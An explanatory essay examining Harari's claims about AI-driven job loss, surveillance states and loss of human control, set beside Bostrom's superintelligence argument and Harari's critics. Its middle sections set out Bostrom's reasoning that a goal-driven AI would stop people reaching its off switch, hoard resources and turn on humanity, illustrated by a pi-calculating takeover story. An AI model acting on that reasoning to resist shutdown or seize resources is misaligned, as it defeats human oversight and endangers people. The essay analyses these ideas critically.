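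### Jobs that people do better

Harari does not deny that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them, but he argues that a new job helps people only if they do it better than an algorithm. His example in *Homo Deus* is the design of virtual worlds, which might employ many people until algorithms learned to do that too.

Economists have a standard reply called comparative advantage. It holds that people can be worth employing even if machines are better at everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each do two kinds of work, with these results per hour:

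| | Reports written | Lessons planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI system is better at both. But it could write two reports in the time it takes to plan one lesson, whereas a person could write only half a report in the time they take to plan one. If the system moves one hour from lessons to reports, it produces 20 more reports and 10 fewer lessons. People can plan those 10 lessons in five hours, which means writing five fewer reports. Together they produce the same number of lessons and 15 more reports, so it is worth employing people to plan lessons. Harari's premise that people must do a job *better* than machines is therefore wrong as it stands.

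Comparative advantage does not guarantee a decent wage, however. Nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have the AI system do the same work:

highest hourly wage = (person's output per hour ÷ AI system's output per hour) × cost of an hour of AI

For lessons, the ratio is 2 to 10, so the person can earn at most a fifth of what an hour of AI costs. That is $40 an hour if AI costs $200 an hour because computing power is scarce, but only 40 cents if anyone can rent another system for $2 an hour. The comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Cheap AI would also make lessons and reports cheaper, which helps, but the person still has to pay for food and rent, which may not fall in price nearly as much.

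Something like this has happened before. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) describes how the earnings of Britain's handloom weavers fell to bare subsistence as the power loom spread. In Northamptonshire, large numbers of former cloth workers moved into farm labour, which paid much less than weaving once had. They were not useless in Harari's sense, because they could still find work, but that work did not protect their standard of living. If the best wage people could earn were too low to live on, they would be unemployable for practical purposes.

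*21 Lessons* adds another reason why a person's skill might not save their job. AI systems, unlike people, can be connected to one another and updated together. If the World Health Organization identified a new disease, it could inform billions of AI doctors almost instantly. Two self-driving cars approaching a junction could act as parts of one algorithm and avoid a misunderstanding. Harari concludes that in some fields it might make sense to replace everyone, even if some humans were still better than the machines individually. He gives less attention to the risk that a faulty update would also reach every AI doctor at once. Human doctors seldom all make the same mistake at the same time, so hospitals would have a reason to keep some of them as a check.

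### Starting again at fifty

Harari thinks workers will find it harder to retrain than they did in the 20th century. Farm workers who lost their jobs then went into car factories, and factory workers became cashiers at Walmart, each time exchanging one low-skill job for another. A 50-year-old cashier would find it much harder to become a software engineer. Even those who managed it might have to retrain again within a decade, and Harari suspects that many people would lack the mental stamina.

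The argument's weak point is its assumption that the new jobs will be in software. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026) warns in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that this work ends when the buildings are finished, but electricians can take it without having to reinvent themselves. Many workers also adapt without changing occupation. Arntz and colleagues cite evidence that earlier computerisation changed the tasks people did within their jobs more than it moved people between occupations.

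Goldman found that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most when they lose a job to AI, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Five extra weeks can be painful for a family, but people who find work after a longer search are not unemployable.

### Work and political power

Harari's last premise is that governments look after their people because they need them. He told the Carnegie Council that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools and hospitals for the masses in the 20th century because they needed healthy, educated soldiers and workers. A state that needed neither might stop investing in its people. Those with no military or economic use would then have no political power, and a small elite would hold it instead.

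Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. They do no paid work and fight in no wars, but they vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. People who lose their economic value lose the power to strike, which is serious, but they do not lose the vote for that reason alone. Harari could answer that a vote matters only as long as those with money and weapons respect it.

Harari thought Swedes would probably be all right, because their government would tax the big companies and support people without work. He thought Bangladeshi textile workers were in more danger. If automation destroyed their jobs, the profits might go to companies in California, and he compared expecting Washington to tax Google and Amazon for the workers' benefit to believing in Santa Claus. This is his most persuasive case, because Bangladeshis have no vote in the United States, where the money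 would be.

Harari also thought the fear of becoming useless had already affected politics. He wrote that the people who carried out the Russian and Chinese revolutions were vital to the economy but had no political power. In his view, many supporters of Donald Trump and Brexit in 2016 could still vote but worried that the economy was ceasing to need them, so they used their votes while these still counted.

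Frey and colleagues tested part of this for the United States. They compared the growth in industrial robot use in each local area's main industries with the change in the Republican share of the vote between 2012 and 2016. Trump gained more where exposure to robots had increased more, and this held after they controlled for trade, offshoring and the importance of manufacturing. Local conditions might have influenced both robot use and votes, so they also estimated exposure from each area's earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots in other countries. They found the same relationship.

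They then calculated that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. They advise caution about this result. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided them.

The study supports the view that automation helped Trump, but not necessarily Harari's explanation that voters feared becoming irrelevant. It compares places, so it cannot show what individual voters were thinking. People in areas with more robots may instead have been angry about lost jobs and lower pay. The study also looked at factory robots and did not cover Brexit. Harari called technology's share of the blame for the crisis of liberalism "debatable".

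### The job market at the end of 2026

AI can now do far more than when Harari wrote, but American employment figures do not yet show a useless class. Unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, Xinhua reports. Payrolls fell by 6,000, when economists had expected a gain of 86,000. The job market was therefore weak, but employers were not dismissing people in large numbers.

The unemployment rate would be a poor way to detect a useless class because it counts only people who are looking for work, not those who have given up. The share of adults working or looking for work is more informative, and it fell to 61.8% in November. One month's change means little, though, and an ageing population also pushes the figure down. Frey and colleagues cite a more worrying projection from 2016, that 24% of American men of prime working age would be out of work by 2050 if the trend continued. That trend began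 long before chatbots, and men who are out of work may still be employable.

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg notes that the count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The number has not risen steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, a record, but only 1,265 in October.

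The clearest warning sign is in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. That left their employment in the most exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no widespread job loss across the economy.

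Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the decline. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist with the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

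These findings do not fit Harari's example of the ageing cashier very well. Those affected include software developers and customer service staff in their early twenties, many of whom have the kind of education he expected displaced cashiers to lack. Older colleagues seem to benefit from knowledge gained through practice, which is harder to find in a textbook or a model's training data. This knowledge may be the closest thing to a third kind of skill, but people usually acquire it in the junior jobs that employers are now filling less often.

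Goldman's economists expect AI to displace more workers in the years after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). They think it could eventually displace one worker in 11, and that companies may wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they have with earlier kinds of automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would be a severe shock, but whether it produced a useless class would depend on how many of those people found other work and what it paid.

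## Harari beside Bostrom, his critics and his rise as a public voice on AI

After describing the useless class in *Homo Deus*, Harari spent two paragraphs on a worse possibility. He wrote that thinkers such as Nick Bostrom doubted people would live to become useless, because an AI that surpassed human intelligence might exterminate them first. Harari himself feared almost the opposite in those years, that AI would do exactly what its owners told it to do, but by 2026 he was warning about both dangers.

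### Why a machine might turn on people

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom (2012) had set out the core of its argument two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a highly intelligent system could aim only to calculate more digits of pi. He thought an AI with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

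Bostrom also claimed that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so very capable systems would tend to pursue them whatever they were ultimately for. Staying in operation is one. A rough calculation shows why:

expected digits of pi = (1 − chance that someone switches the system off) × digits if it keeps running

If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the system off, its expected output is only 90% of the digits, and it can gain the rest by making sure nobody reaches the switch. The system does not need to value its own survival for this to hold, and the same reasoning applies if its goal is making paperclips or curing cancer.

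Gathering resources is another, since more computers mean more digits and advanced technology could turn almost any matter into computers. Even a modest goal might not limit this, because a system built to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that there were 32. People are a possible threat to such a system and also a supply of matter. It might cooperate with them while that produced the most digits, then turn on them when it no longer did.

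*Superintelligence* adds that the first system of this kind might get so far ahead that no one could stop it, and argues that the default outcome could be "existential catastrophe". In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational systems would tend to do if their desires were random. They would tend to keep those desires unchanged, as Bostrom expected, and to favour choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. Gallow found no general tendency to gather resources, and thinks the results support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best. But companies do not choose their systems' goals at random, so this tests how general Bostrom's claim is and is limited evidence about any particular AI.

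### What Harari left out

In *Homo Deus*, Harari gives two possible reasons for the AI to kill people: "fear" that they will switch it off, or "some unfathomable goal of its own". He then describes a corporation that builds the first superintelligence and tests it by asking it to calculate pi. The AI takes over the planet, eliminates humanity and turns the known universe into a computer that works on pi for billions of years.

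The story is easy to remember and keeps Bostrom's conclusion that a harmless-looking goal could lead to disaster, but Harari leaves out much of the reasoning. He presents self-protection and the pursuit of a goal as alternative motives, whereas in Bostrom's argument the first follows from the second. The word "fear" also suggests that the AI must have feelings, so a reader who doubts that computers will ever have them could dismiss the danger. Harari also calls the AI's goal "unfathomable", though calculating more digits of pi is a goal people can easily understand.

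Harari repeated this mistake in his 2018 *Atlantic* essay, even though he insists that intelligence does not require consciousness, a point Bostrom's argument also depends on. He wrote that science fiction makes much of computers that become conscious and try to kill everyone, but that there is no particular reason to expect them to become conscious. He argued that people should instead fear AI because it will "probably always obey its human masters".

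That is a better answer to Hollywood's version of the danger than to Bostrom's. The pi machine carries out its instruction far too thoroughly, without being conscious or rebelling. If obeying means doing what the owners would actually want, Harari needed to give a reason to think that a system much cleverer than its owners would keep obeying, and he does not give one in the essay.

### Crude AI first

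Harari had put the point correctly a year earlier, in a review of *Life 3.0* that Gulf News carried. He agreed with Max Tegmark that the real problem is a highly competent AI with the wrong goals, which need not be evil or a robot. He also thought Tegmark was "probably correct" to treat superintelligence as an event of cosmic importance.

Harari objected that Tegmark had neglected the combination of AI with biotechnology, which would let fairly crude AI manipulate people long before superintelligence arrived. He imagined hordes of bots that exploit people's emotions to sell them things, an "apocalypse by shopping", rather than assassin robots. He also doubted that politics could work on Tegmark's scale, since governments barely manage to plan for decades. He asked who had time to worry about AI taking over the planet when they had Donald Trump and Brexit to deal with.

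This is a reasonable case for tackling manipulation first, but it does not make the later danger smaller. It also assumes a long gap between crude AI and superintelligence. If the gap is short, governments have to prepare for both at once.

Harari also sometimes doubted that the owners would stay in charge. At the Carnegie Council in February 2017, an audience member asked who would control the algorithms. Harari replied that humans very likely would in the short term, but that algorithms might later become too sophisticated for anyone to understand. Authority would then pass "even from the elite to the algorithms". In *Homo Deus*, he suggested that because companies are already legal persons that can own property and sue, an algorithm might one day own a transport business without having to obey any human.

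This is hard to reconcile with an AI that always obeys. Harari may have been thinking of different periods, since in the 2018 essay he calls a rebellion of sentient machines unlikely "in the coming decades". Elites could also lose authority without a rebellion, as a bank does when it follows a loan program that it cannot explain. But owners who no longer understand what their system is doing have little control over it.

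### Digital dictatorship

As long as humans control AI, Harari's greatest worry is digital dictatorship, in which a regime uses AI and mass data to watch and steer its whole population. AI makes this cheaper. His real-world example is the West Bank, where he says Israeli algorithms analyse Palestinians' calls, posts and movements, so that surprisingly few soldiers can control about 2.5 million people. In the 2017 talk he described software that notices when a man who waters his olive grove every day breaks his routine. He also imagined a North Korea where everyone wears a bracelet that measures blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone who reacted angrily to a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a prison camp the next day.

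AI might also make dictatorships more efficient. Harari sees democracy and dictatorship, like capitalism and communism, as rival ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. This concentration was a weakness in the 20th century, when nobody could process everything centrally and quickly enough. It could become dictatorships' main strength because machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put the records of a billion people in one database would get much better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. If it also made everyone hand over their DNA and medical history, it would gain an immense advantage in medical research.

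The psychologist Steven Pinker challenged Harari on this in a conversation filmed in Kyiv in September 2019. Ian Parker described it in a February 2020 *New Yorker* profile, republished by the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University. Pinker pointed out that Western governments could have put a camera in every room decades ago but had not, partly because they had little interest in doing so and partly because people in a democracy would have resisted. Harari replied that the KGB could never have hired enough agents to go through the recordings, and that AI removes this limit. Pinker said that these were the problems of totalitarian societies and occupying powers, and that the key was to prevent one's own society from becoming like China.

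Pinker is right that surveillance needs a government willing to impose it, and Harari makes much the same point when he compares North and South Korea. This counts against the idea that AI will turn democracies into dictatorships, but AI could still make existing dictatorships stronger. The weak part of that argument is Harari's assumption that more data will lead to better decisions. Even with more data, dictatorships would still make mistakes because officials are afraid to report bad news and nobody can remove a leader who ignores it.

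One of Harari's examples shows how crude such a system can be. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's software misread this as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake. A regime can frighten people with such a system even if the system is inaccurate.

### What reviewers made of the books

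By the time *21 Lessons* came out, Harari's two earlier bestsellers had won admiring reviews from "some tough critics", as the historian Dominic Sandbrook acknowledged in *Literary Review*. The Arts Desk, a British culture site, called the new book "a lucid and essential read". Calum Chace, who writes about AI and employment, liked Harari's bluntness about mass unemployment but wanted a fully worked-out argument. The journalist James Bloodworth (2018) found Tegmark's *Life 3.0* similar in many ways to *Homo Deus*, since both authors encourage readers to prepare for a fundamental change. Their advice is similar, but Harari gave two paragraphs to the danger at the centre of Tegmark's book.

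Gavin Jacobson attacked *21 Lessons* in the New Statesman in August 2018. He complained that Harari had assembled it from newspaper columns and answers to readers' questions, that its lessons were too vague to guide anyone, and that it was full of banalities such as "Humans have bodies". His more serious objection was that Harari described political crises and then advised people to understand themselves, but offered no thoughts on collective action.

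Much of the book's advice deserves this criticism. On AI, Harari does make the political demand that data ownership be regulated so that a small elite cannot control it all. But to work out how, he calls on scientists, philosophers, lawyers and even poets. When Parker asked what politicians should do about the threats from technology, he replied, "I don't know what the answer is." A writer can usefully describe a danger without knowing how to prevent it, but readers can reasonably expect more from a book of "lessons".

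Another criticism is that Harari's claims are too big to check. Steven Gunn, who supervised his doctorate at Oxford, told Parker that *Sapiens* had got past the experts by asking questions so large that nobody could say "this bit's wrong". Gunn was explaining the book's success more than attacking it, and he was not talking about the two later books. *Homo Deus* is easier to check because it gives specific examples of AI's progress.

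One of these, Harari's claim that a Hong Kong venture-capital firm appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board in 2014, is false. Parker followed the footnote to an article that makes clear there was no such appointment and that the press release was meant to lure gullible news outlets. Harari seemed untroubled and argued that his larger point about AI still held. It may well hold, but he had offered VITAL as evidence for it, and readers who trusted the footnote were misled.

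Harari also let a publisher change his text for political reasons. In 2019 readers noticed that the Russian edition of *21 Lessons* omitted a discussion of Russian misinformation about the annexation of Crimea, which Harari had replaced with a passage about false statements by Donald Trump. The concession was awkward for an author who warns about governments controlling what people believe. He defended some of the changes as an acceptable compromise to reach Russian readers, and said he was not willing to write any lies.

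### A critic whom Silicon Valley admires

Technology executives were among Harari's greatest admirers. Nellie Bowles, who followed him around California for The New York Times (2018), reported that Reed Hastings of Netflix threw him a dinner party and that X, the secretive research division of Google's parent company, invited him in. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, thought it "insane" that Harari was so popular in the industry, because his argument undermines products that make money by holding people's attention.

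Harari was puzzled too. He told Bowles that perhaps the executives did not find his message threatening, and that this possibility worried him. He also said some of them might be frightened by the effects of their own work. As a rule of thumb, he said, a person coddled by elites probably does not want to frighten them. He added that elites can absorb a critic, who becomes "the intellectual entertainment".

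Hastings gave a simpler reason. Harari carries no phone and spends a lot of time contemplating, and Hastings wrote that "we see in him who we wish we were". Parker suspected that executives would rather look anxiously towards the distant future than rewrite their privacy policies. Harari made this easy because he proposed few policies and described some of the social harm done by companies like Facebook as bugs that good engineers were trying to fix. The blogger John Battelle had urged the whole industry to read *Homo Deus*, but in November 2018, in Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware*, he called Harari "tech's favorite self-flagellant".

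*The pandering platitudes of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022) suggests that Harari and the technologists share a belief in the almost unlimited power of computing, even if they disagree about whether it will save or destroy humanity. This would explain why his warnings flatter the industry, since saying that a company's product could rule the world implies that the product is extremely powerful.

None of this means Harari was wrong, and some people in the industry took him seriously. After his visit to X, he and his publisher told Bowles that younger employees had worried about whether their work was making society less free, while the executives generally thought their impact was positive.

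### From tool to agent

Harari became a public figure very quickly. His husband and manager, Itzik Yahav, turned down an invitation to the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2017 because the panels were "not good enough". A year later Harari spoke on the main stage, between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. In Kyiv in 2019 he offered what he thought might be the defining equation of the century:

B × C × D = AHH

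Biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. Nobody could put numbers into this formula, but it is useful because it shows that if any of the three is close to zero, so is the result. Keeping data out of the wrong hands could therefore protect people even from very powerful computers.

At that time Harari kept away from campaigns, and he told Parker that his team was "very careful" about endorsing any petition. This changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In March 2023 he published a *New York Times* article with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology. According to Fortune (2023), they argued that the race to dominate the market should not set how fast companies deploy AI. The same month he signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.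 In September, Fortune reported, he told the CogX festival that humanity had needed a century or more of terrible experiments, including imperialism, communism and Nazism, to learn to live with industrial technology, and added, "Maybe we don't survive it this time."

Harari also joined the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and others in writing a 2024 paper in *Science* on extreme risks from AI, including humans losing control of it. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

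By then he no longer described AI as an obedient tool. In the Next Big Idea Club podcast *Unstoppable Us*, he discussed AI as the first technology that can take power away from people. This idea is central to *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, which describes AI as an agent because, unlike a printing press, it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself.

*Nexus* also gives a better account of Bostrom's argument, this time with a paperclip factory and no mention of a frightened machine. Harari adds the real case of Facebook's algorithms, which the company had set to increase user engagement and which spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. This is good evidence that a badly chosen goal can do great harm without any malice in the machine, but it does not support the rest of Bostrom's argument, since those algorithms did not protect themselves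 or gather resources. Harari also revised his view of dictatorship, warning that an AI might take power more easily from a single suspicious ruler than from a democracy, where many institutions share power.

In 2026 his warnings became more urgent. In July he suggested that AI could be a "great manipulative psychopath", a phrase the journalist Jiménez Barca (2026) used as a headline in *Yuval Noah Harari*. The phrase fits his old distinction between intelligence and consciousness, since it describes something that can exploit feelings without sharing them. In an Oxford lecture that month he went beyond his warning that humans could be hacked through their data. According to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he said that machines would increasingly produce the words in which people think, and would control people who identify with those thoughts.

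In August he told *The Economist* that humanity might lose control of AI as early as 2028, according to ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026). In 2017 he had placed this in the "longer term". The new claim is hedged, but it will be much easier to judge than most of his forecasts because it has a date.

Harari still worries about the people who own the technology. In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he explained why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. But he no longer considers human tyrants the worst possibility. "Fascism is still human," he said in a conversation that The Nerve published in October as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). The same month, IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари* reported his warning that people in a world of AI could end up in the position of livestock. He had made a similar comparison in 2018, when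 he wrote that people were becoming like docile cows that produce data instead of milk, but at that time he expected their owners to be a human elite.

He still talks to the industry. In November 2026, The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*, on a Microsoft-branded site, presented his conversation with the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman. But technology companies now have more reason to see him as a threat than they did in 2018. Rules on data ownership would have made their business harder, but the ban he signed up to in 2025 would stop them from building what several of them have named as their goal.
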